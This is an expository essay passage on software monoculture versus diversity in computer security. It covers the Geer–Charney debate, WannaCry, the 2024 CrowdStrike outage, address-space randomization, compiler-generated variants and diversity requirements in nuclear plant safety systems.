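Some items on Ranum's list also protect less than they seem to. His first item was default settings, but most machines share these because many owners never change them. Patch levels make no difference when the flaw has no patch. Firewalls and antivirus programs can help even then, but they have flaws of their own. The Witty worm of 2004 spread through a flaw in a security product, and Geer compared it to a disease that attacks the immune system.

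Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted much of Ranum's case. In his 2010 essay *Software Monoculture*, he noted that the Storm worm had reached between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He attributed this limited spread to differences in networks, settings and defences. Storm is a weak example, though, because it spread mainly through emails that tricked people into opening it, and many computers escaped because their users were careful or never saw the email.

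The research firm Securosis, also writing in 2010, agreed with Ranum's conclusion but found his reasons weak. It thought companies had become much better at recovering from attacks than at preventing them, and that the internet had kept running through 15 years of constant break-ins. That record is good evidence about ordinary attacks but weaker evidence about rare disasters. A disaster with a 5 percent chance of happening each year would have about a 70 percent chance of not happening in the seven years after the 2003 report.

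### Would two or three platforms be enough?

Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist and a former computer crime prosecutor, debated Geer at the Usenix conference in Boston in June 2004. He argued mainly about the remedy. By Geer's account, he in effect conceded that monoculture was a danger and asked what the alternative was.

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, reported in Princeton CITP's account of the debate that Charney thought splitting the market equally between two operating systems would cost a great deal and achieve little, because attackers would learn to write attacks that worked on both. Such attacks might not even be necessary, since Slammer had disrupted the whole network while infecting less than 0.2 percent of the machines on it. Fisher (2004), in *Security Experts Debate Danger of Computing Monoculture*, quotes Charney's conclusion that the world would have to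 diversify operating systems "not into two but into millions".

Charney's own figure implies a much smaller number of operating systems, about 500. If they were equally common, each would run on 0.2 percent of machines, so an exploit for one could reach about as many machines as Slammer did. But no market could supply even 500. Bradner (2004), who had himself warned about monocultures, thought it would be next to impossible to find more than three, and called the warnings "accurate but irrelevant".

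Slammer is unusual, however, because most of its damage came from the traffic it sent, which network operators can filter without changing anyone's operating system. One reader of Felten's account cited an estimate that data passes through about 12 points on an average journey across the internet, any of which could block it.

Against an attack that destroys data, even a few platforms help considerably. Suppose, as before, that each platform has an independent 5 percent chance of falling in a year, and that harm grows as the square of the share of machines lost. With n equal platforms, the expected harm is

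0.0025 + 0.0475 / n.

No number of platforms can bring this below 0.0025. Two platforms achieve half of the possible reduction, three achieve two-thirds and ten achieve 90 percent. Schneier wrote in 2010 that two is little better than one, and compared this with the hundreds of potato varieties in South America. On these assumptions, however, adding the second platform reduces it more than adding any finite number of later ones combined.

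The formula leaves out Charney's main point, that attackers would adapt. Unless the two systems share a flaw, an attacker who wants to attack both halves of a divided market has to find a flaw in each and write an exploit for each. Geer thought this would require much more skill and so reduce the number of attackers. He also argued that the constant noise of amateur attacks hid professional ones. If he was right, diversity could make professional attacks easier to notice even when it could not stop them.

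Separate platforms may also share components. Lipner and Schmidt made this point in *monocultures are for potatoes, not computers*, an earlier reply from Microsoft to Strassmann. They noted that Unix and Linux systems from apparently independent suppliers contained the same programs for handling mail, file transfers and internet names. Customers might not know that their security depended on code their supplier had not written and perhaps had not examined. This is a good reason to doubt that systems from three different suppliers have independent flaws.

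Even three platforms with no shared code would be open to attacks on the protocols they shared. *Risks of Monoculture* gives the example of SYN flooding, in which an attacker asks a server to open many TCP connections and never completes them, so that the server runs out of room for genuine ones. The weakness is in how TCP opens a connection, so even a correctly written program can have it. Geer was right that a shared protocol does not give every program the same bugs, but he was too quick to dismiss the protocol as a source of common vulnerability.

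### The audience's vote and Felten's answer

The moderator, Avi Rubin, asked the audience to vote before and after the debate. Krazit (2004), in *Usenix*, reported that about two-thirds of the few hundred people there seemed to favour more diversity. According to Felten, Geer lost some support during the debate and Charney gained some, but Geer kept a clear majority.

The vote is weak evidence about who was right. Geer was a former president of Usenix, and Fisher described an audience wearing Linux shirts. Listeners could also agree with both speakers, because the one-sentence positions Rubin had requested from them were compatible. Geer argued that monoculture endangers security, and Charney argued that the proposed remedy would do little to improve it.

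Felten raised his hand for both, before and after. He thought that greater diversity would improve security but that the critics of monoculture had no convincing way to bring it about. He suggested ensuring real competition between software makers and letting customers respond to the risk.

Felten had explained earlier that year why they might do so. His blog, Freedom to Tinker (2004), describes a "monoculture penalty" on popular products, which attract more attackers and help infections spread faster. A customer who switches to a rarer product avoids this penalty, so he suspected that a properly working market would solve the problem.

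*Risks of Monoculture* is less optimistic. It describes a tragedy of the commons, in which the internet as a whole would gain from diversity but each user has reasons to choose the popular product. Both accounts can be partly right. Someone who leaves Windows becomes safer and also slightly slows the next Windows worm, which helps everyone who stays. Customers have a reason to consider only their own safety, so even a competitive market would probably produce less diversity than is best for everyone.

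### Who pays for several systems?

Michael Gartenberg, an analyst at Jupiter Research, thought that companies should not pay for diversity unless another system did some job better. He argued that a company with several operating systems takes on the security problems of each (Olavsrud, 2003, *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*). He noted that CERT, a centre that tracks software flaws, had issued 29 security advisories the year before, and that 16 of them involved Linux or other open-source products.

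Those 16 advisories show that the alternatives had flaws, but the argument for diversity requires only that different systems have different flaws. The advisories are better evidence that diversity creates extra work, because staff who look after both Windows and Linux have to watch for flaws in both. Gartenberg also recalled that Mac users regularly suffered from viruses in the early 1990s, when Apple had more than a tenth of the market. This supports his view that any popular system becomes a target, though if several systems were popular, each would be a smaller target.

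Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft pointed out in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that diversity would also make custom software more expensive, because a company that writes its own applications would have to develop them for each platform. He compared computers to an airline's fleet, as did Lipner and Schmidt. In the 2004 debate, Charney gave the example of Southwest Airlines, which flew only Boeing 737s so that any of its pilots and mechanics could work on any plane. He acknowledged that an order grounding the 737 would ground the whole airline, but said Southwest accepted this risk in return for the savings.

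The airline example also suggests a cheaper form of diversity. If regulators grounded every 737, passengers could still fly with airlines that used other aircraft. Similarly, each company could run a single operating system, with different companies choosing different ones, like the hospitals in the earlier example. None of them would have to train its staff twice. Geer came close to this idea in his reply to Charney. "I don't care what you get," he told the audience. "I just don't want it." He said that some organisations would always fail to patch, and that those that had chosen another system would escape the resulting attacks.

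Under this arrangement, companies would still have to exchange files and messages between different systems, and software makers would have to write for more than one system.

Neither side had measured the costs or the benefits. Rob Enderle, another analyst, complained that the supporters of diversity had no evidence that anyone had analysed its cost or risks. Brooks (2003) answered him with an example in *Rob, are you actually paid to do this?*, an angry open letter. A worm aimed at Microsoft software had stopped a local internet provider's mail for a day, and as a result a consultant Brooks worked with had lost a job worth 2,000 Australian dollars. But Brooks admitted that he had not seen even a rough estimate of the total damage.

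With a 5 percent yearly risk, the formula above gives an expected harm of 5 percent of a total loss for one platform and about 2.6 percent for two equal platforms. For a company that would lose $10 million if all its computers failed, the second platform would save about $240,000 a year. If it costs more than that in staff, training and software, the company is better off without it. There is no saving if the company's losses are proportional to the number of computers lost.

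### Uniformity as a defence

The objections about cost assume that diversity makes a network safer. The US Air Force had reason to question this when it decided to buy only desktop computers with virtually the same versions of an operating system and applications. It asked for a workshop on the risks, which took place in October 2007 with 18 speakers from universities and industry. Ken Birman wrote the workshop report with Fred Schneider. The report is part of Schneider (2008), *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, and divides attacks by the kind of weakness they exploit.

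| Type of attack | What it exploits | Effect of making machines alike |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in how someone set up the machine | Helps, if experts choose the settings |
| Technology | Mistakes in the software itself | Lets one exploit reach more machines |
| Trust | Too much trust between machines or programs | Gives attackers fewer kinds of entry point |

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computers, each set up by a different person who has a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake. On average, ten machines will be set up wrongly, and the chance that all of them will be right is about one in 23,000. If all the machines use the same settings, with the same 1 percent chance of a mistake, there is a 99 percent chance that all of them will be right. The average number of machines set up wrongly is still ten, because a single mistake now affects all 1,000. But experts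 can check one set of settings much more easily than a thousand.

Uniformity has a similar advantage when attackers exploit trust between computers. Organisations often group computers into what the workshop called an enclave, whose members trust one another more than they trust outsiders. If an enclave contains several kinds of computer, an attacker can break into whichever kind has a usable flaw and reach the others from there. Schneier made the same argument in 2010, writing that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest component. But the problem comes from combining diversity with too much trust, and the workshop report recommended limiting what machines in an enclave could do to one another.

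Birman and Schneider advised the Air Force to proceed with its uniform desktops but warned that attackers would respond by looking for flaws in the software itself. They therefore wanted automatic variation within the standard product, which could defeat some of these attacks without a second operating system. They reached the same conclusion in a published article, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), where they called the usual view of monocultures an oversimplification.

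Birman and Schneider's recommendation depended on configuration mistakes being a common way for attackers to get in. The speakers believed this was the case but provided no data, although the report suggested that the National Security Agency probably had some. Birman and Schneider also cautioned that current attacks are a poor guide to future ones, since a hostile state has little reason to use a subtle attack while an obvious one still works.

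CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, described much the same trade-off in another government programme of standard desktops. It expected the desktops to be easier to maintain from day to day but probably more vulnerable to flaws that defenders did not yet know about. Geer himself wrote in ACM Queue that the effect of uniformity on security was a "head-scratching question".

Schneier changed his mind mostly because of expertise. He had told eWeek a few years earlier that monoculture was less secure but cheaper. By 2010 he thought that one operating system set up by experts was far more secure than two set up by people who knew each less well. A reader who worked with such systems agreed, and said he had never met anyone who could manage both Unix and Windows competently. Another asked why an organisation could not employ an expert in each. It could, but the choice would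 again depend on cost.

Schneier still called monoculture dangerous and diversity important. He compared computer networks to birds, which raise a few young carefully, rather than lobsters, which lay thousands of eggs and lose nearly all of them. He concluded that protecting existing systems deserved more effort than diversifying them.

### Would diversity have stopped WannaCry?

Ranum and Gartenberg could both cite WannaCry as support. Machines with Microsoft's patch were safe, even if they were otherwise identical to infected ones. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have protected organisations that had not patched. Good administration would therefore have prevented most of the damage to the English health service at far less cost than replacing Windows.

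But the trusts had two months to install the patch, and many did not. One benefit of diversity is that it limits the damage when administrators fail to do what they should. A hospital with half its desktops on Linux or macOS would have kept those machines running, because WannaCry's exploit worked only on some versions of Windows. Charney expected attackers to respond to diversity by attacking several systems. The WannaCry attackers did not need to, because Windows was so common, so the case does not show whether they could have.

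The trusts' experience also fits Birman and Schneider's argument, since local independence had brought uneven patching but no useful variety. Centrally managed, promptly patched desktops would probably have done better against WannaCry. They would have done worse if the worm had appeared before the patch, because even a perfectly managed machine would then have had the flaw.

The hospital could not easily have chosen a different operating system for some equipment. The manufacturer of an MRI scanner, for example, chooses the scanner's operating system and usually controls its updates. The hospital could separate the scanner from the rest of its network, but it could get diversity only by buying scanners from makers that used different systems.

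### The CrowdStrike failure

The largest later test came from a faulty update, not an attacker. The security company CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a new data file to Windows machines running Falcon. According to the company's analysis, the file made Falcon try to read a 21st value from a list of only 20. Because Falcon ran in the core of Windows, reading past the end of the list crashed the whole computer.

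CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed about 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so technicians had to delete the file by hand. This was a common-cause failure, not a cascade failure, because no machine passed the fault to another.

Most Windows computers escaped the outage because they did not run Falcon, so Ranum was right in one respect. But he had counted differences in security software among the things that prevented a monoculture, and here the affected machines failed because they shared the same security software. Falcon's customers included airlines, hospitals and banks, many of which ran it on most of their Windows machines. The outage therefore hit a large share of the computers that some essential services depended on, even though it hit only a small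 share of the world's computers. The 2003 report's 50 percent cap on each operating system would not have prevented this, because Windows could have stayed under the cap and still run on far more than the 8.5 million machines affected.

However, diversity would have helped the affected organisations. Falcon also ran on Macs and Linux computers, which did not crash. Charney's objection does not apply here, because the crash was an accident and nobody was going to rewrite the faulty file to crash the Macs as well. An organisation could also have used another company's security program on half its Windows machines, which would have kept that half running without anyone having to learn a new operating system.

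Brooks's letter quotes 2003 advice from Gartner, a research firm, to spread critical functions or key groups of staff across different desktop platforms so that some could keep working during an attack. One of Schneier's readers described an organisation that kept working this way after a McAfee antivirus product mistook a Windows system file for malicious software and disabled its Windows computers. The organisation got through the day on its few Linux and Mac machines. A few computers on other platforms can therefore be far more useful than their number suggests, if the right people have them.

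The failure also shows a limit to Gartenberg's advice to install patches quickly and add security tools. Falcon was a security tool, and the machines that crashed had promptly received its latest update. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1 percent of customers' machines first and noticed the crashes before continuing, it could have limited them to about 85,000. The company later adopted such staged releases. These cost almost nothing and keep machines temporarily different, but they delay protection for machines that get the update later.

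An attacker who reached the same 8.5 million machines could have done much worse. Help Net Security's *Tech stack uniformity has become a systemic vulnerability* (2024) describes a hypothetical attack that encrypts and steals the data on millions of computers and leaves malicious code in their firmware, the built-in software that starts the hardware, where formatting the disk would not remove it. Many of CrowdStrike's customers took days to recover even though the fix was to delete one file, so their experience gives little reassurance that they would recover quickly from such an attack.

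### When finding flaws becomes cheap

In his answer to Charney, Geer assumed that it took rare skill to find and exploit flaws in several systems. He gave a hint of how quickly this could change when he noted that part of the Windows 2000 source code leaked in February 2004 and people found vulnerabilities in it within a week. In 2026 AI laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported rapid progress in AI systems' ability to carry out cyber attacks with little human help. If such systems cut the cost of producing an exploit to a tenth, exploits for three platforms will together cost less than a third of what one used to.

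Attacking three platforms would still take about three times the resources of attacking one. How often an attacker has working exploits for all three at once matters more. Suppose an attacker has a working exploit for any given platform a certain fraction of the time, independently of the others.

| Chance of having an exploit for a given platform | For all three at once | For at least one |
|---|---|---|
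| 1% | 0.0001% | 3% |
| 5% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 90% | 72.9% | 99.9% |

If an attacker has a 5 percent chance of having an exploit for any given platform, diversity cuts the chance of total loss 400-fold. At 50 percent it cuts the chance only fourfold, and at 90 percent it hardly helps. Charney's objection therefore becomes much stronger if AI gives attackers exploits most of the time. But a fall from 50 to 12.5 percent would still be a large gain, so diversity would lose most of its value only if exploits were almost always available. The real chance of total loss would probably be higher than the table suggests, since an attacker could use one AI system to look for the same kind of mistake in all three platforms.

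Defenders can use the same systems. Lipner and Schmidt described Microsoft's use of automated tools to remove flaws before releasing its software, and AI can help remove flaws that older tools missed. If it reduces an attacker's chance of success from 5 to 1 percent per platform, the attacker becomes 10,000 times less likely to compromise all three platforms together than to compromise a single one. Faster repair would make diversity more effective, because an attacker would rarely have exploits for every platform at once.

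After a patch is written, administrators still have to install it. If they patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days, following the pattern that Qualys found, about a quarter are still unpatched after 59 days, the time between Microsoft's patch and WannaCry. If they patched half every week instead, only 0.3 percent would be unpatched by then. But a patch also helps attackers find the flaw it corrects, and AI may speed this up too. If an exploit appeared one day after the patch, about 91 percent of machines would still be vulnerable, even at the weekly rate.

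AI could also weaken Gartenberg's objection while strengthening Charney's. Much of the cost of a second platform comes from needing people who understand it, and an AI system that helps administrators configure and patch unfamiliar software might reduce that cost. A reader of Felten's account suggested another benefit of diversity that does not depend on how many flaws attackers can find. Competing systems could try different ways of preventing whole classes of vulnerability, and customers could see which worked. This would matter more as individual flaws became easier to find, because a design that rules out a type of mistake leaves no flaws of that type for attackers to find.

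## Diversity produced automatically within one product

Artificial diversity uses software to make copies of one operating system differ in ways that users never notice. It can produce millions of variants, whereas no market could supply the millions of operating systems that Charney thought the world would need. Birman and Schneider recommended it to the US Air Force. It usually leaves the same flaws in every copy but varies the details that an attacker needs to exploit them.

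### Programs that behave alike but differ inside

In *Operating System Protection Through Program Evolution*, Cohen (1993) listed ways to turn one program into many equivalent versions automatically. He counted two programs as equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. A tool could swap an instruction for another that does the same job, reorder instructions that do not depend on one another, or insert instructions that do nothing. An attack that works on one version might then fail on the next. According to Homescu, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Large-scale Automated Software Diversity*, Cohen aimed to make attacks take too much effort to be worth carrying out. He did not claim that these changes would make attacks impossible.

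Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997), in *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, built and tested a simple form of automatic diversity. They pointed out that a programming language leaves many details open, such as the spacing between items in memory. Compilers usually settle these details the same way every time, though they don't have to.

Their test concerned the buffer overflow, the kind of flaw that Slammer exploited. A buffer is a fixed space that a program sets aside for input. If the program copies in an input that is too long, the excess overwrites whatever lies next to the buffer. This often includes the return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function (a self-contained piece of the program) finishes. An attacker who overwrites the return address can choose what runs next, but he needs to know the distance from the buffer to the return address and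 the address of the code to run. When all copies of a program are identical, he can find both by examining his own copy.

Forrest and colleagues changed a compiler to add random padding to each request for more than 16 bytes of stack memory, where functions keep their working data. The padding ranged from 8 to 64 bytes, in steps of eight. It changed the distance from the attacker's input to the return address that the attacker needed to overwrite, which defeated a published attack on a Linux printing program. The two programs the researchers timed ran about as fast as before. But each padded request had only eight possible sizes, so an attacker who could keep trying would soon have found the right one. The attacker also needed the address of the injected code, which was still easy to find because Linux kept a copy of the attacker's input at a predictable address.

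### Address-space layout randomization

Address-space layout randomization (ASLR) varies where the operating system loads a program and its libraries in memory. Without it, the same library tends to load at the same address on every machine. ASLR shifts the whole region of memory by a random offset each time the program starts. The program still works because the operating system fills in the correct addresses when it loads the program. An attacker does not know the offset, and a jump to the wrong address usually crashes the program.

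With b random bits there are 2ᵇ possible offsets. If the offset stays fixed, the attacker can try each one in turn, and the right one is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence. The average number of guesses is therefore

(1 + 2 + … + 2ᵇ) / 2ᵇ = (2ᵇ + 1) / 2,

or about 2ᵇ⁻¹. For 16 bits that is about 32,768 guesses, and each further bit doubles the number.

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization* (2004), Shacham, Page and colleagues measured how long this takes by attacking PaX, a set of security additions for Linux, on a 32-bit computer. Twelve of the 32 bits in an address gave a position within a page, the unit in which the computer manages memory. PaX did not randomize the top four bits, so that programs could still reserve large blocks of memory. That left 16 bits to randomize for libraries.

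The target was the Apache web server, to which the researchers had added an overflow like one found in an Oracle add-on. Each guess sent the processor to a possible address of a library function that pauses the program. A wrong guess crashed the process handling the request, and Apache started another with the same layout. A right guess made the connection hang for 16 seconds, which revealed the offset and so the address of every other function in the library, including one that runs any command. In ten trials the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, and 216 on average.

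That average implies about 150 guesses a second. The table applies the same rate to other numbers of bits.

| Random bits | Average number of guesses | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32,768 | 3.6 minutes |
| 20 | about 524,000 | 58 minutes |
| 28 | about 134 million | 10 days |
| 40 | about 550 billion | 115 years |

The conditions favoured the attacker because the two machines shared a fast local network and Apache was running up to 150 processes at once. But even an attack ten times slower would have taken only 36 minutes, so 16 bits of randomness were too few. Shacham and colleagues estimated that 32-bit systems could use at most 20 bits without major changes, while 64-bit machines would have at least 40 available, though an operating system need not use them all.

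Choosing a new offset after every guess helps only as much as adding one bit of randomness. The attacker can no longer rule out offsets that have failed, so the average number of guesses rises from about 2ᵇ⁻¹ to 2ᵇ.

Wrong guesses cause crashes, which a defender can watch for. Shacham and colleagues doubted that this would help, because a server that shuts down after a crash lets anyone take it offline. If the server tolerates nine crashes a minute, an attacker finds a 16-bit offset in about two and a half days. Finding a 40-bit offset under the same limit takes more than 100,000 years, so crash detection is much more useful when there are many random bits.

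The effect of address randomization on a worm depends on the worm's design. If Slammer had sent one guess to each random address and had faced 16 random bits, its numbers would have taken more than six days to double instead of 8.5 seconds, and the outbreak would have died out if administrators had removed infections within about nine days. But each wrong guess would probably have crashed a database. A worm written for randomized targets could also keep guessing at each server it found, and Shacham and colleagues concluded that ASLR slowed worms only slightly on 32-bit machines.

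An attacker may not need to guess, because some flaws let an outsider read part of a program's memory, and a single address read this way can reveal the offset of a whole region. *SoK*, a survey of automated diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, describes an attack that uses such a leak to read the running program's own code and then builds an exploit for that particular copy. Forty bits of randomness give no more protection against this than 16. Frequent changes to the layout do help, because the leaked information goes out of date.

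### Variants from a compiler

ASLR moves a library as one block, so distances within the library stay the same. A compiler can also vary the code inside the library.

This matters because attackers now mostly reuse code already on the machine. Modern operating systems block the execution of instructions from memory that a program can write to, so attackers can't simply send in their own code. They instead string together gadgets, which are short sequences of existing instructions that each end in a return.

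Some gadgets occur by accident. *Profile-guided Automated Software Diversity* (Homescu, Neisius and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of the four bytes 89 11 01 C3. They encode two harmless instructions, one that stores a value and one that adds two numbers, but if the processor starts at the second byte, it reads an addition to memory followed by a return, which is a gadget. The compiler can remove this gadget without changing the program's behavior by inserting the byte 90, an instruction that does nothing, between the second and third bytes.

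Inserting such instructions at random broke 99.99 percent of gadgets but slowed some programs by up to 25 percent. Homescu and colleagues therefore used profiling data, which records how a program spends its time, to reduce the slowdown. The 2015 article reports an average slowdown of 5 percent for its compiler. The 99.99 percent figure measures how many gadgets found in one copy fail in another. An attacker who obtains a particular copy can still find the gadgets that work in it.

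Homescu and colleagues estimated that building a million different versions of the Firefox browser would cost about $7,000 to $13,500, or roughly a cent each, at April 2013 prices for rented computers. An app store could give every customer a different version. Support is harder because the same crash may look different in each version, but the developer can reproduce any version from the random number used to generate it.

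### Running variants side by side

Both methods fail if the attacker learns the random values. In *N-Variant Systems*, Cox, Evans and colleagues propose a design that needs no secrets. It runs two or more variants on the same input and checks whether their behaviour differs.

Suppose one variant uses only addresses in the lower half of memory and the other uses only addresses in the upper half. Any address an attacker sends is valid in at most one of them, even if the attacker knows the whole arrangement. If the address lets the attacker take over one variant, it crashes the other, and the monitor detects the disagreement and stops both.

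This resembles N-version programming, but it does not rely on separate teams happening to make different mistakes. In *Security through Redundant Data Diversity*, Nguyen-Tuong, Evans and colleagues design the variants so that no single input can compromise all of them by a given class of attack. The guarantee covers only that class. An attack that overwrites a neighbouring value at a known distance, without using a full address, could affect both variants in the same way.

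Galois' *Automated Software Diversity*, a blog post on work for DARPA, the American military research agency, describes using this approach to protect older applications. Each variant repeats the work, so running two takes about twice the computing, a much larger overhead than a 5 percent slowdown. Ordinary differences between variants, such as the exact time at which each reads the clock, can also cause false alarms.

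### Windows Vista and the claim of vindication

In 2006 Microsoft announced that its next operating system, Windows Vista, would include ASLR. Geer told eWeek that this was "real vindication for us". In under three years, he said, the idea had gone from something that could get a person fired to a product plan at Microsoft.

Vista supports the 2003 report's diagnosis more than its remedies. Microsoft had accepted that sameness helped attackers, but the report recommended that society depend less on Microsoft, and eWeek put Windows at 97 percent of desktops that year. If one company can vary its own product, the case for capping its market share is weaker.

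The effect of automatic variation depends on which attacks it stops. eWeek expected ASLR to block most of the buffer overflow methods that worms used, and said that about two-thirds of worm attacks relied on such methods. By that estimate, about a third of worm attacks would have been unaffected even if ASLR had worked perfectly.

Adoption was also slow. In the June 2013 figures that Hernandez-Castro and Rossman used, 37 percent of desktops still ran Windows XP, Vista's predecessor. Their diversity score would have been the same whether or not Windows randomized its memory. Windows 7 inherited ASLR from Vista, but WannaCry's exploit still worked on it because randomization defeats only exploits that depend on memory locations it changes.

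### Flaws that every copy keeps

Cohen's definition of equivalence also limits his method. If all variants must give the same output for the same input, they must all give the same wrong output when the program's logic is wrong. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that many exploitable holes lie within behaviour that the programming language defines, and that their method deliberately preserved that behaviour.

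The NATS failure came from a mistake of this kind, and a randomized backup would have shut down just as the original did. The same limit applies to protocols. Every variant of a web server has to open TCP connections in the standard way, so a SYN flood can exhaust them all. If someone learns to break a cipher or signature scheme that a program relies on, the same attack, such as a forged signature, will work on every variant.

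Updates can also make every variant fail together, because the maker sends the same change to every copy. If Falcon had been diversified before the CrowdStrike failure, every variant would still have received the faulty file and tried to read the missing 21st value. The memory beyond the list might have differed between variants, so some might not have crashed, but nobody could have relied on that. Someone who stole the maker's update key could also send malicious code to every variant as easily as to identical copies.

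Stoller and Liu, in *Algorithm Diversity for Resilient Systems*, propose generating variants that use different algorithms for the same task. This could catch mistakes in one algorithm, but the variants would still share any mistake in the description of the task.

### Different keys, same design

Forrest and colleagues described their random details as automatically generated "secrets" that do not affect correct programs but that an attacker must have. Baudry and Monperrus describe two other methods that work this way. One gives each machine its own artificial instruction set and uses a key to translate it into the real one, which turns code from outside into gibberish. The other adds a secret prefix to each keyword in a web application's database commands, so that commands an attacker inserts do not run.

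In all these cases, the copies have different secrets but the same design. An attacker who takes one copy apart learns how the mechanism works but not the values that other copies use. Diverse designs use different mechanisms, so a flaw in one may be absent from another.

A root of trust with a unique key in each chip has diverse secrets. Each chip signs its attestations with its own key, so someone who steals one key can forge attestations from that chip only. A remote party that discovers the theft can reject that key without rejecting any other device. If all chips held the same key, one theft would compromise them all, and revoking the key would cut off every honest user.

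But the circuits and start-up code that protect the keys are the same in every chip. If a flaw lets malicious software read the key of the device it runs on, one exploit can collect a different key from each of a million devices. Longer keys would not help, just as more random bits do not help against a memory leak. The flaw could also be in how the chips generate their keys. If a faulty generator could produce only 65,536 different keys, an attacker could list them all, and in a million chips, about 15 on average would share each key.

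Unique keys give better protection when stealing one requires physical work on the chip. If a laboratory needs two days to extract each key, a hundred keys will take 200 days. Even so, one stolen key could let many machines deceive a remote party that accepts any genuine chip and does not notice when machines share a key.

A chip maker could also vary the start-up code with a compiler, but this conflicts with attestation. A device usually attests to its software by reporting a fingerprint, a short number computed from the code, and the remote party checks it against a list of approved fingerprints. A million variants would have a million fingerprints. Shacham and colleagues noted the same conflict between recompiled programs and security tools that check whether files have changed. ASLR avoids the conflict because it changes only the program's position in memory, not the stored program. For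 compiled variants, the maker could handle the fingerprints by recording the random number used to generate each variant and recomputing its fingerprint when needed. Every variant would still contain any logic error in how the start-up code checks signatures.

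## Industries and networks that require diverse designs

Randomized copies of one program still share its logic errors. Some industries use separate designs where such an error could be disastrous. American nuclear regulators want protection against a mistake that disables every copy of a digital safety system, and aircraft makers put dissimilar computers in their flight controls. The Ethereum blockchain and the root of the internet's naming system also use several independently written programs, by custom rather than law.

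### Nuclear plants

A reactor's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if they leave the safe range. It usually has several identical channels that vote, so one broken sensor cannot prevent a shutdown. But a software mistake would be in every channel.

Nuclear regulators worried about common-cause failures before reactor control systems contained much software. In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission asked reactor makers to examine their designs for such failures, according to *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guide that US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff use to review digital control systems. One of the rules that followed requires two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction that work on different principles. One must use control rods. The other often adds boron, which absorbs neutrons, to the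 cooling water, so it has no rods to jam. For the protection system, the rules require diversity only "to the extent practical".

Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) explains how to find places that need diversity. As Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes the method, an analyst divides the control systems into blocks, such as computers or local networks, chosen so that a failure inside one should not spread to others. For each kind of block, the analyst assumes that all blocks of that kind fail together and works out what would happen in every accident that the plant's safety report covers. If the plant would exceed its limits, it needs more diversity or a good reason for not adding it.

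The method requires a judgment about which blocks are similar, and it lists six kinds of diversity to use in making that judgment. It does not multiply the failure rates of similar blocks, a step that Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown to be unsafe.

| Kind of diversity | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Design | Analogue circuits and digital computers |
| Equipment | Products from two manufacturers |
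| Functional | Control rods and boron |
| Human | Separate teams of designers or testers |
| Signal | Pressure readings and temperature readings |
| Software | Different algorithms or programming languages |

"Design" here means the underlying technology, a narrower sense than separately developed implementations.

The list did not specify how many of these differences a plant needed. NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems*, a 2010 study written largely at Oak Ridge, reports that plant owners found the method hard to apply when they replaced analogue systems with digital ones. They typically concluded that human diversity was the safest kind to claim, because they could not tell which other combinations the regulator would accept. This was unfortunate because separate teams can make the same mistakes.

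The study therefore described three acceptable strategies. The strongest combines fundamentally different technologies, such as an analogue system and a digital one. The next combines different digital technologies, such as ordinary processors and field-programmable gate arrays, which are chips whose circuits the buyer configures. The weakest uses two processor designs, such as Pentium and PowerPC, and adds other differences to compensate for their similarity. The study also offered a way to score a system's diversity. The NRC guide says nobody has benchmarked this score and that it should not be the only justification for a design.

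The guide is stricter about what diverse parts may share. Each part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts may not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could stop the function, or maintenance tools that could damage both. One faulty testing device could disable two systems that otherwise have nothing in common, and comparing product names would not reveal that risk.

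The applicant argues for its own design, and NRC staff review the argument. Most of the evidence is documents and analysis, because it is impractical to run two safety systems through every possible accident and compare the results.

### Why the NRC now accepts alternatives

Under the policy the NRC adopted in 1993, if a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have another way to perform that function or a substitute for it. The backup could be non-safety equipment of sufficient quality or an operator with enough time to act.

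The nuclear industry argued that modern hazard analysis had since dealt with the worries behind this policy. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), the NRC's senior staff official, asked the commissioners to let some important safety systems operate without an automatic diverse backup. He cited better design processes and better ways to assess a plant's overall risk. The commissioners agreed in May 2023, and the current guide applies the new policy. A diverse backup is still required if the failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and the applicant cannot show that other measures are adequate.

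One alternative is testing, but the guide requires the tests to cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A device with 16 on/off inputs has 65,536 combinations and about 4.3 billion sequences of two combinations. With 64 inputs, covering every combination once at a million tests a second would take about 585,000 years. Testing can therefore replace diversity only in very simple devices. Another alternative is a watchdog timer, a circuit that puts the equipment in a safe state if the computer stops responding. The timer must not depend on the computer's software, so it adds a small amount of diversity itself.

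Applicants can also argue from risk. Dorman conceded that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of a digital common-cause failure with confidence, so his solution was to assume a pessimistic value. Suppose a plant needs an automatic shutdown once a year, a software flaw prevents it one time in 1,000, and the operators and other equipment then fail to prevent damage to the reactor core one time in 2,000. The flaw adds a yearly risk of one in two million. The NRC's general guidance treats an increase below one in a million as very small, so the owner could argue that a diverse backup is unnecessary.

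The weak point is the figure of one in 1,000. If it should have been one in 100, the added risk is one in 200,000, and the argument fails. Dorman said that for the most important systems, staff would not accept a claim that some design technique had made the failure less likely by a stated amount. This restriction is sensible because nobody has the data needed to support such a claim.

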